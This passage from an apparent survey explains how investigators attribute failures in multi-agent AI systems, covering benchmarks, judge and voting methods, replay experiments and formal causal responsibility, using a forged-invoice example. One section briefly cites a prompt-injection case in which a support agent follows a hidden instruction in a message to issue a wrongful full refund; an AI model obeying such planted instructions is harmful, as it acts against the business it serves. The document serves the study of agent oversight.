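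Much of DeFA's advantage disappears if near misses count. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the all-at-once procedure found the exact step in 14.7% of the logs but came within three steps in 72.8%, slightly ahead of DeFA's 69.0%. That margin covers much of a typical log, since most have no more than ten steps. Still, an investigator who already plans to re-run that part of the log may not need the more elaborate method. Someone who wants to name an agent needs more precision, because the next step often belongs to a different agent.

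### Auditing handovers and testing error types

A dependency shows that one agent used another's output, but not whether it used that output properly. For each step, *BLADE* therefore picks at most two earlier steps that the agent probably relied on, and classifies how the agent used them. The agent may have used its source faithfully, misread it, accepted it without a required check, passed on an existing error or repaired one. In one failed run, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reported them as Honolulu and Quincy. This check attributes the error to the agent that misread the result.

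The final judge uses these findings only as advice. It reads the whole log and may choose any step, including one that the audit passed, which avoids DeFA's problem of excluding the right step too early. On Who&When, *BLADE* found the exact step in 31.0% of the Magentic-One logs and 54.0% of the others. All-at-once reading with the same model, Jev, reached 24.1% and 50.0%, so most of the score comes from the model and the audit adds a few points. The audit costs an estimated $1.90 for all 1,228 logs in the study.

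*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) checks which types of error occurred before identifying the agents involved. It turns each type of error into a statement, such as "an agent deviated from the specified task requirements", and uses a model to classify the statement as supported by the log, contradicted by it or undetermined. The model then identifies the agents involved, possibly several, only for supported statements. This should suit failures that no single agent's entries reveal, such as two agents working from inconsistent assumptions.

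VerifyMAS had mixed results, measured by F1 score, which falls when a method misses faulty agents or blames innocent ones. On Aegis-Bench, a benchmark that allows several faulty agents per run, it raised the agent score of one small Qwen model from 27.6% to 47.9%. On Who&When, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 55.6% to 43.3%. Who&When accepts only one agent per failure, so naming a second counts as a mistake even if that agent also contributed. The type of error is evidently hard to identify too, since scores for naming both the right agent and the right type of error stayed below 8% for every model that Qiao and colleagues tested without extra training.

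### Several judges instead of one

An investigator can also combine several judgments. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, in which a judge proposes an agent and a step, and three evaluators review the proposal. Each evaluator gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and AgentLocate picks the answer with the highest total confidence. The developers then train the judge on these reviews. On the short Who&When logs, a small Qwen model trained this way identified the right agent in 69.0% of cases and the right step in 38.1%, compared with 31.0% and 19.0% without the training.

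AgentLocate also takes much less computation than *AgenTracer*, which prepares its training data by replaying runs with changes. But its evaluators aren't fully independent, because each sees the judge's answer before giving its own, and they may also share the judge's biases. Xia and colleagues find that judges often blame agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. In the invoice office, a judge with this bias would focus on the approvers and might miss the reader.

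In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents that did the work also give their opinions on what caused the failure. The method starts with a list of every component that could have failed, including software, hardware and people. Each agent reviews its own part in the run and notes anything suspicious about the others. In the full version, the agents then read one another's reports and question one another. Finally, each agent votes in private and may accuse any number of components, including itself.

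The votes have different weights, on the theory that an agent knows its own work best:

weight = 0.25 + ½ × (1 − d/N)

N is the number of components, and d is the number of components on which the vote differs from a vote accusing only the voter. Suppose the invoice office's five components are its four agents and the payment software. The reader accuses itself, so d is 0 and its vote has a weight of 0.75. Approver A accuses the reader, so d is 2 and the weight is 0.55. B, which never opened the file, accuses the reader and itself, so d is 1 and the weight is 0.65. The clerk accuses B, so d is 2 and the weight is 0.55. The weights of the votes against each component add up to 1.95 for the reader, 1.20 for B, and zero for the others.

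Unlike the other methods, this scheme ranks agents directly, but it ranks them by how much suspicion they attract. A and B contributed equally to the payment, yet one has a high score and the other has none. The scheme also assumes that agents are willing to report their own mistakes.

To test the method on harder cases, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues built a benchmark called BLAME with two simulated workplaces. One is a clinic where software agents, a robotic walking aid and a parent influence a child's rehabilitation. The other is a trading firm with twelve agents. The researchers planted faults such as a doctor who misreports a patient's pain, an incorrect sensor reading, and an analyst who invents a corporate scandal.

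The agents judged more accurately alone. When each wrote a report and voted without seeing the others' reports, the method beat a single judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Letting the agents read all the reports before voting cut accuracy in the trading firm by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. One data feed there contained a harmless oddity, results dated in the future, which most agents had noticed. On their own, they usually still accused the real culprit. After reading that the others had noticed the oddity too, many added the analyst who used that feed to their votes, and the analyst often received the most votes. Letting the agents question one another recovered only part of the lost accuracy in the trading firm and made the results worse in the clinic.

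The comparison with a single judge probably overstates POIROT's advantage. POIROT is told the true number of culprits and names that many components, whereas the single judge must return exactly the right set, apparently without knowing the number. On the short Who&When logs, the full version of POIROT with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right agent in 57.9% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the single judge. But all-at-once judges with other models reached about 62–64% in the tests of DeFA and *BLADE*. The finding about shared reports doesn't depend on this comparison, since every version of POIROT used the same voting rule. That finding is a good reason to collect opinions separately, whoever gives them.

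### Planted errors are easier to find

*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, does not need human judgement about what caused a failure. Liu, Xi and colleagues replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and inserted an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), a study that trains on the benchmark, they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. The successful original of each run shows what would have happened without the error, so there is better evidence than in Who&When that the labelled error caused the failure.

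Judges score far higher on it than on Who&When. On a sample of 300 text-based runs, simple all-at-once reading found the right step in 68–72%, compared with 15–18% on Who&When. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of the same 300 runs, and it named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs on which Deng and colleagues scored agents. The kind of agent system doesn't explain the gap between the benchmarks. *BLADE* compares planted and natural failures on Magentic-One alone, using the same model and the same all-at-once prompt, and the judge found the step in 78.7% of the planted failures and 24.1% of the natural ones.

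Natural failures are harder to trace partly because their logs are longer. Even with its audit, *BLADE* found the step in 78.8% of planted Magentic-One runs with four to seven agent steps but in only 56.1% of the longer ones, and most natural logs are longer still. A planted error also stands out because it interrupts a run that was going well. Natural failures tend to contain more than one error, so the judge has to decide which flawed step mattered. When the audit found that an agent had misused a source, that step was the labelled decisive error 59.5% of the time in the planted Magentic-One runs, but only 11.9% of the time in Who&When.

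Some planted runs also contain fields that reveal which event is the error. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the instructions its coordinator issues. In 636 of 811 runs, exactly one event differed from its ledger entry, and that event was the planted error. *BLADE* was tested with such fields removed, so they didn't affect its scores, but a study that left them in could report inflated results. Scores on natural failures are therefore a better guide for investigating a real incident, even though the labels on those failures are less certain.

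### Is there one right answer?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that giving each failure a single label is a mistake. A team can often solve a task in several valid ways, and the step that looks wrong depends on the way the observer expected. In the paper's example, an agent writes code where one analyst would have searched the web first. That analyst blames the decision to write code, while another accepts it and blames a later step. A benchmark that allows only one answer marks one of these analysts wrong, and would do the same to a model that gave that analyst's answer for equally good reasons.

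MP-Bench measures how much experts disagree about which steps caused a failure. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they considered a cause. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

In and colleagues then rank the steps in each run by how many experts marked them, and compare this with a ranking from several readings by a language model. They score the match from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from Magentic-One, against 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled systems, against 0.31 for a random ranking. They conclude that models are good at this task and that earlier benchmarks understated their ability.

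The experts disagreed, but this doesn't show that they would disagree about the decisive error, because nobody asked them to identify it. In the forged invoice example, suppose one expert marks only the reader's action, another marks the reader's and B's, and a third marks the reader's and both approvals. They agree on only one of the three marked actions, but all of them could still say that the reader made the decisive error. Much of the disagreement in MP-Bench may be about what else went wrong.

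The conclusion about the models is weaker still. A score of 0.44 is well above chance but leaves plenty of room for error, and it gives partial credit for a ranking, so it can't be compared with accuracy on a single step. The progress on Who&When is also evidence against blaming the labels for everything. In 2025 the best procedure found about one in seven of the 184 labeled steps, and DeFA now finds about half of them. Better models and methods could hardly have improved this much if the labels were close to arbitrary. How much further they could improve is unclear without knowing how often a new expert would agree with the labels.

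Deng and colleagues offer some evidence that doesn't depend on labels. They took a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures and replaced its own analysis with DeFA's diagnoses. The agents then solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of the new spreadsheet tasks. A diagnosis can evidently be good enough to help repair an agent, but accusing one requires a higher standard, since a repair can help even if it fixes only the second most important mistake.

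MP-Bench shows why an investigator should keep more than one suspect. Combining one reading of the log from each of three models generally matched the experts' ranking better than combining three readings from a single model, and models from different developers complemented each other best. In the invoice office, most readings would probably name the reader, and a few might name an approver. Dropping the approvers at this point would repeat the mistake of the but-for test, and an investigator would get no warning of this from a judge that must always name one culprit.

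Readers disagree partly about facts, such as whether the money would have stayed if B had refused. Re-running the day with that one change can answer that question. They also disagree about whether B should have refused, which re-runs can't settle because it depends on what the company told B to check.

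## Testing suspects by re-running the system

If the system still runs, an investigator can test a suspect by going back to the moment before the suspect's action, changing that action and seeing whether the harm still happens. This is called replay, and it has four steps:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspect action.
2. Replace that action, leaving everything before it as logged.
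3. Let the agents continue on their own, record whether the harm occurs, and repeat this several times.
4. Do the same with the original action in place, and compare how often the harm occurs.

The fourth step is necessary because language models can behave differently each time, so a run may succeed on a second try even if nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls the unchanged re-runs a placebo. Canale and Soulis had small models do back-office work for a simulated online shop and kept 62 failures that rarely turned into successes when restarted before the first irreversible action. But when they restarted these runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% succeeded. Without a placebo, an investigator who had changed the action could credit such successes to the change.

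Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to propose one replacement action for each failure. They scored each proposal by its success rate over five runs minus the success rate over five unchanged (placebo) runs from the same step. The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 percentage points. In one case, an agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent a faulty email about it. Changes at either of two steps could repair this failure. A new email at step 43 fixed all five runs, against one in five for the placebo, and looking up a particular order at step 34 fixed three in five, against none. Changing a refund at step 42 made things worse, with no successful runs against three in five for the placebo.

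Restoring the state is often the hardest part, because an agent's next move can depend on open web pages, files and databases as well as earlier messages. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) couldn't replay the published Who&When logs when they built *DoVer*, a debugging system based on replay, so they had to produce new failed runs, saving the state at each step.

If no states were saved, software can rebuild the state at a given step by repeating the run up to that point. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a recorder stores every request to a model or tool together with the response. During replay, the system restarts and receives the recorded responses as long as its requests match the record. From the step under test onward, the agents call the real models and tools. The replayed part doesn't resend emails or repeat payments, but the live part could, so an investigator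 of the forged invoice would need a stand-in for the bank. Across 536 failed runs, this kind of replay reproduced the same failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for starting from scratch.

Some runs can't be rebuilt exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replay for 80 of 111 runs by coding agents. The other 31 printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. The study dropped those runs because continuing from a different state would test a different history. An investigator can't drop the run that caused the harm, so they have to report the mismatch.

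### Choosing the replacement

The result also depends on what replaces the action. Suppose that the reader would pass the same forged invoice 95% of the time if asked again, and that both approvers approve whatever the reader passes.

| What replaces the reader's mark | Question it answers | Does the money go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (delete) | Did the payment depend on the mark? | No, because the approvers review only marked invoices |
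| "Suspect" (correct) | Would the right decision have prevented the loss? | No |
| A new decision by the same reader (resample) | Was the mistake bad luck? | In 95% of re-runs |
| Referral to a human (safe default) | Would the prescribed precaution have prevented the loss? | Only if the human misses the forgery |

Correcting the mark suggests that the reader determined the outcome, while resampling the mark lowers the risk by only five percentage points. Both results are right, because resampling measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step. An agent that makes the same mistake every time will show no effect when resampled, so a low score is not a reason to clear it.

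Deleting an agent's output can put the system in a state it would never normally reach. If the payment software crashes because an invoice lacks the invoice-reading agent's mark, no payment goes out, but the investigator learns little about that agent.

A correction can include information that the agent never had. If it adds that the supplier has disowned the bank account, almost any agent could have stopped the payment by writing it. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by allowing only one replacement action, deleting free-text explanations from it and shortening other text. Even a fair correction shows only that a better decision would have helped. If the forgery was flawless, the agent that read it had no way to make that decision.

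Safe defaults tend to make any agent that could have stopped the process look responsible. If the clerk could halt payments, replacing its filing with a halt would save the money, even though nobody expected the clerk to check invoices. The default should be an action the agent's instructions required, such as the reader referring invoices with new bank accounts.

Whatever the replacement, the investigator also has to update everything that the original action changed. If the reader's message now says "suspect" but the payment database still says "genuine", the approvers face a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that editing only what agents see measures only the effect of that information. To measure the action's total effect, the investigator has to start the re-run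 before the action and let its consequences follow.

### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose the investigator wants to know whether a warning from the reader agent would have helped, and that the approvers now sometimes refuse invoices without one. The investigator re-runs the system 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the reader agent's message edited, so that it still marks the invoice as genuine but adds that the bank account is new. The money goes out in 18 of the unchanged runs and 10 of the edited ones.

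difference = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40

standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 20) ≈ 0.130

95% interval ≈ 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.130, or 0.14 to 0.66

The interval excludes zero, so the warning probably matters, but it could prevent the loss in anywhere from one run in seven to two in three. The formula is also rough for samples this small. A method based on Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better, gives an interval of about 0.12 to 0.61.

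With five runs of each kind, four losses against two would give the same difference of 0.40, but the interval would extend from −0.15 to 0.95. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs. For coding agents, *VERSE* (2026) uses a safeguard that takes fewer runs. It counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. If unchanged runs succeed 28% of the time, two successes in a row would still happen by luck about 8% of the time.

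Even a precise difference describes only what tends to happen from that point on, whereas the investigation is about one payment. Each unchanged re-run can be paired with an imagined twin in which every chance event is the same and only the warning is new. Money went out in 18 unchanged runs but only 10 edited ones, so the warning must have prevented the loss in at least 8 of the 18. It can't have prevented more than 10 losses, because the money stayed in only 10 edited runs. Ignoring sampling error, the probability that the warning would have prevented this particular loss is between 44% (8/18) and 56% (10/18). More runs of the same kind would make these two limits more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them.

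### When everything after the change varies too

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that estimates such outcome distributions, with confidence intervals. At a given step, it can resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent has seen, or switch to another model for the rest of the run. The user defines the harmful outcome. To find the step that caused it, the tool resamples each step in turn and runs the system forward from there many times.

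The difficulty is that resampling a step also gives every later step another chance to go differently. Shah uses the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Step resampled | Re-runs with a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 50% |
| 2. Decide to refund | 50% |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% |
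| 4. Write a confirmation | 100% |

The look-up seems as important as the decision, but only because resampling the look-up makes the agent decide again. Shah therefore names the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision. After that step, the agent is committed to the refund. An investigator could also solve this problem with a placebo, by keeping the original look-up and re-running everything after it. The refund would still go out 50% of the time, so resampling the look-up adds no effect.

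Shah's rule tends to select the last agent that could have prevented the harm. Suppose a checker reviews each refund before it goes out and stops one wrongful refund in ten. With enough re-runs, resampling the checker has a clear effect, so the rule selects the checker rather than the agent that decided to refund. Looking for the decisive error tends to select the earliest agent. The two rules can point to different agents from the same re-run results, so an investigator should choose one beforehand.

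Shah tested the method on simulated processes with known causes. In a three-step process whose middle step determined the outcome, the tool found that step. When harm requires two bad steps together, the tool estimates Shapley values instead. These tests show that the calculations work when the cause is known, but not how well the tool would work on a real incident. Its demonstrations use mock tools, and tools with real side effects are outside its scope.

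### Treating a repair as proof

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a simpler score. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the system works out what would follow from each.

responsibility = 1 if at least one of the three corrections leads to success; otherwise 0

A correction that works once gets the same score as one that always works. The score also doesn't account for runs that would have succeeded without the correction. If a run succeeds 20% of the time regardless of what happens at a step, at least one of three tries will succeed 49% of the time, giving a harmless step the full score.

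Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in mathematics, coding and web research. The total is not entirely reliable, because the passes and failures listed for the coding benchmark add up to more than its number of tasks. For coding tasks, the system ran the repaired programs. For web tasks, a language model predicted whether each repair would have worked, so those results still depend on the guesswork that replay is meant to remove. In a manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two web benchmarks, these predictions were 90.9% and 86.2% accurate.

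The model proposing the corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one web benchmark and by 6 on the other, but made little difference in mathematics and slightly improved the results in coding. Some of the web repairs may therefore have worked because the answer leaked into the correction.

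*AgenTracer* uses replay to produce labels for training a judge. Starting at the first step of a failed run, a language model given the right answer proposes a small correction, and the system re-runs from there. If the run still fails, the method moves on to the next step. The label is the first step whose correction makes the run succeed. The method also plants errors in successful runs, as Who&When Pro does. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labeled runs from six multi-agent systems.

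The search stops at the first successful re-run, so lucky successes bias the labels toward early steps. If each re-run has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, the search has a 59% chance of stopping before it reaches an error at step 5. A correction that gives away the answer has the same effect, while a poor correction of the true error makes the search continue past it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also relay an objection from Who&When Pro that *AgenTracer* regenerates the whole run, so the part before the change may differ from the original.

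The labels were still useful. Without seeing the right answers, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on these labels found the exact step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs in Who&When, up from 3.5% before training, and in 37.3% of the others, up from 5.6%. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested do better with plain prompts. People labeled Who&When by reading its logs, so these scores measure agreement with human readers, not whether the replay labels identify true causes.

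In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay the case under investigation. A judge names a suspect step, the system runs again with a correction designed for that diagnosis, and the judge uses the result to revise the diagnosis. Across four benchmarks, this method located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judge. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues also tried placebos and corrections at the wrong step, which helps rule out that any interruption would have saved the run.

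### Identical snapshots that diverge

All these comparisons assume that the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored five copies of each, and confirmed with hashes that each copy was identical to its snapshot.

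The five copies matched one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

The differences arose because the snapshot didn't save the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. A computer usually takes its random numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, the seed. The original run had already used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, while each copy started again at the beginning. The copies therefore all had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, all the differences disappeared. Rebuilding the state by repeating the earlier steps also worked at all 24 points, since this moves the sequence forward.

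Comparing restored copies only with one another would have missed the error. Checking final results would have missed it too, because the program retried failed tools until they worked, and every run ended with the same grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change a language model's behavior. But someone investigating a harmful outcome can't count on retries to cancel out such differences. If a bank check failed in the original run but works in the replay, the loss may disappear for a reason unrelated to the suspect.

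In a second environment, they copied back the old database files, but this had no effect because the program continued to use the version in memory. No error message appeared, and they discovered the problem only by comparing the database contents.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behavior to its history should publish a replay certificate. This is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run in which nothing has been edited, with the required rate fixed in advance. It should also count the restorations that failed. The kind of agreement needed depends on the claim:

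- *Pathwise agreement* means that, with the same random events, the restored run repeats the reference run exactly. It is needed for a claim about how this particular run would have gone.
- *Distributional agreement* means that restored and live runs produce the same range of outcomes, within a margin set beforehand. It is enough for a claim that a change makes the harm more or less likely.

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro all re-run agents, but none reports such a measurement. Their findings may still be right, but readers can't tell how much of an effect might come from faulty restoration. Canale and Soulis come closer by checking that every observation before the change matches the record byte for byte. In general, that check can't detect a hidden difference that matters only later, such as a different position in a random number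 stream. This limitation matters less in their simulated shop, where the tools don't behave randomly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's certificate is still a proposal, and they have not yet carried out a full study that meets their own standard.

### Models that can't be replayed exactly

Many agents use models that run on a provider's servers, where exact replay may be impossible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. All 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. Four comparisons are very few, but the result fits what is known about hosted models. Their answers can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes together, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

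An investigator can still keep everything before the change the same. The software can return the model's earlier answers word for word from the log, so the hosted model generates only what comes after the change. The investigator then runs the edited and unchanged versions many times and compares how often each ends in harm. In the invoice office, the investigator could report that adding the warning reduced the share of re-runs that lost money from 90% to 50%, along with the interval and the model version. The investigator could not conclude from this that the company would have kept its money on the day.

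Even the weaker claim requires the same model that was running when the harm occurred. If the provider has replaced it, the re-runs test its successor. Alternating edited and unchanged runs also helps, because a change to the model during the test then affects both groups about equally.

Distributional agreement is also hard to establish after an incident, because the harmful run happened only once and a single outcome doesn't show how much outcomes vary. The operator has to compare live continuations with restored ones in test runs of the same system, which are easier to arrange before anything has gone wrong.

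### When the change makes no difference

Often no single change would make a failed run succeed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

In some failed runs, the agents may never have been likely to succeed. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a given point with the chance of failure from the start. Of 25 natural failures in simulated office tasks, 13 had a point from which failure was distinctly more likely, five would probably have failed from the start, and seven gave unstable results. When an agent was bound to fail from the start, it may be more useful to suspect whoever gave it the task.

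The agents may also have ignored the change or been unable to carry it out. DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, allows for this. It rewrites a message or plan at the suspect step and resumes the run three times. It counts the suspicion as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if at least two follow the new instruction without making real progress. If they follow it and do make progress, the suspicion is partially validated. Any other result is inconclusive.

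Of 234 suspicions tested on web tasks, DoVer validated 49, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive. In one of these, the new instruction was for the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool to do this. Adding that tool and improving the handling of PDF files let DoVer solve three previously inconclusive cases.

A "refuted" verdict applies only to the correction that DoVer tried, since a better one at the same step might have worked. A "validated" verdict is also uncertain, because the rule doesn't compare the corrected runs with unchanged re-runs. Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes could each repair the same failure, so a failure may have more than one valid suspect.

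Changing one agent's action can also make no difference because another agent's action was enough to cause the harm, as with the two approvers in the original invoice case. Twenty re-runs without one approval would only confirm that the other was enough. The investigator has to remove both approvals in the same run to see that they mattered.

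## Scoring agents by actual causation

Under the but-for test, neither approver in the invoice case counts as a cause. The effect of their approvals appears only when both are removed at once. But investigators who change two actions together need a rule for when this is fair. Otherwise, they could make the clerk look like a cause by changing the clerk's filing together with the reader's mark. Definitions of actual causation provide such rules, and the degree of responsibility turns the result into a score.

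### Writing the incident as equations

These definitions need a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. In the invoice office, each variable stands for an event and is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Variable | Event | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| R | The reader passes the invoice | R = 1 |
| A | Approver A approves it | A = R |
| B | Approver B approves it | B = R |
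| C | The clerk files a copy | C = R |
| P | The software pays | P = R AND (A OR B) |

An equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Changing A can change P, but changing P has no effect on A. The model takes background conditions, such as the quality of the forgery, as given, so they can't be causes. If no variable represents the bank's own fraud check, the investigator can't conclude that switching it off caused the loss.

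The investigator works out what would have happened if A had refused by replacing A's equation with A = 0 and recalculating. P is then 1 AND (0 OR 1), which is 1, so the money still goes out. This calculation doesn't re-run the system, so its result is only as reliable as the equations. The payment rule comes from the software, but the claim that A approves whatever the reader passes describes a language model's behavior, and the investigator needs actual re-runs to support it.

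### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The most influential definition of actual causation comes from Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In this modified version, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
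2. Changing the events in the set would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other events exactly as they were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, it requires that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where X is the set under test, x′ gives its new values, W is the set of events held fixed, w gives their actual values, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not happen. W can be empty, in which case the condition is the but-for test.

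| Set tested | Result of changing it | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's pass | The money stays | Yes |
| A's approval | B's approval still releases the money | No |
| Both approvals | The money stays, and neither change is enough alone | Yes |
| The clerk's filing | The money goes out | No |
| The reader's pass and the clerk's filing | The money stays, but changing the pass is enough | No |

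The two approvals are a cause together, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause. The third condition removes the clerk.

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, investigators could also give the other events values they never had. A's approval would then be a cause by itself, because it would have been decisive if B had refused. But this freedom creates false causes. Halpern relays an example in which a candidate wins an election 17–2. The two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the older versions count those two voters as causes, because their votes could have mattered if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to that candidate. The modified version does not count them, because nobody switched.

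### From causes to scores

In Chockler and Halpern's formula, an action that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For any other action,

degree = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this action alone. Du and Chen adapt the formula to the modified definition:

degree = 1 / (events in the cause + events held fixed)

If an agent took part in several causes, they use the highest result. Both formulas give the same scores for the forged invoice.

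| Agent | Smallest cause it belongs to | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Its own pass | 1 |
| Approver A | Both approvals | 1/2 |
| Approver B | Both approvals | 1/2 |
| Clerk | None | 0 |

These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss, and an insurer can't use them to split a bill. Suppose every payment also had to pass an automatic bank check, and the payment for the forged invoice passed. The bank check would score 1, the total would rise to 3, and no other agent's score would change. If the investigator converted the scores into percentages, adding the check would lower the reader's share from 50% to 33%, even though its part in the loss was the same.

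### An approval that came too late

Suppose the software sends a payment as soon as the first approval arrives. A approves at 10:00, and the software sends the payment. B approves at 10:30, after the payment has gone out. Philosophers call this preemption, because A's approval took effect before B's could.

The original payment equation would still give A and B 1/2 each, because it contains nothing about timing. Halpern's solution is to add a variable whose value depends on which of the two was the cause. In a shooting, this could be the side from which the bullet entered the body. Here it can be the software's transfer orders:

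T₁ = R AND A (the software sends the money at 10:00)

T₂ = R AND B AND NOT T₁ (it sends the money at 10:30 if the invoice is still unpaid)

P = T₁ OR T₂

In the actual run, T₁ was 1 and T₂ was 0. If A refuses and the investigator holds T₂ at 0, no money goes out, so A's approval is a cause. If B refuses, the 10:00 transfer has already happened, and holding other events fixed doesn't change that, so B scores 0.

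An ordinary replay would miss this, because without A's approval the restored system would wait until 10:30 and pay on B's approval. The investigator would also have to block the second transfer.

A's score depends on the formula. Chockler and Halpern count only events that have to differ from what happened, and T₂ keeps its actual value, so A scores 1. Du and Chen also count events held fixed, so A scores 1/2. The test may also be unreasonable, because it involves software that receives a valid approval for an unpaid invoice and does nothing. Chockler and Halpern consider the same problem in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle. If they rule out such unrealistic combinations, the score of the child whose rock hit first falls from 1 to 1/2, because they then have to imagine that the other child never threw.

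If the investigator doesn't know whether the software pays at once or at the end of the day, the score can be an average over the two possibilities. With a 60% chance of end-of-day payment, B's expected degree is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. Chockler and Halpern define blame with the same kind of average, but take the probabilities from what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought every rifle was equally likely to be the one with the live bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

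### A halt that nobody ordered

Suppose a human supervisor must halt any payment to a new bank account, but doesn't. Let H be 1 if the supervisor orders a halt:

P = R AND (A OR B) AND NOT H

Changing H from 0 to 1 saves the money, so the missing halt is a cause and the supervisor scores 1, the same as the reader. If two or more supervisors could each have stopped the payment and none did, each scores 1, since any of them could have saved the money alone. But when an invoice needs only one approval, each approver's score falls as more of them approve it, so ten approvers would score 1/10 each.

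This can make far too many agents responsible. In one of Halpern's examples, a patient stays ill because the assigned doctor forgot the treatment, although any of the 99 other doctors could have given it. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes. Halpern suggests either leaving the other 99 doctors out of the model or ranking situations by how normal they are. With a ranking, an alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat just their own patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission remains a cause. Du and Chen avoid the problem by including a variable for a missing action only if an agent had a duty to take it.

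### The legal test of a necessary element

The legal test that counts the reader and both approvers as involved also handles duplicate causes. It is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in detail. It gives only a yes or no answer. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the test to agents that choose their actions at random, then divides responsibility among them using Shapley values.

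The difficulty is in defining "sufficient". Halpern considers a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning and drinking seem sufficient for death, so Claire appears to be a cause. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she wasn't. Halpern objects that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because if Pamela isn't alive then, she is dead anyway.

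*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) avoids this problem by applying the test to one equation at a time. A cause must then reach the outcome through a chain of events, each helping to bring about the next. In the preemption example, B's approval fails the test because it never led to a transfer.

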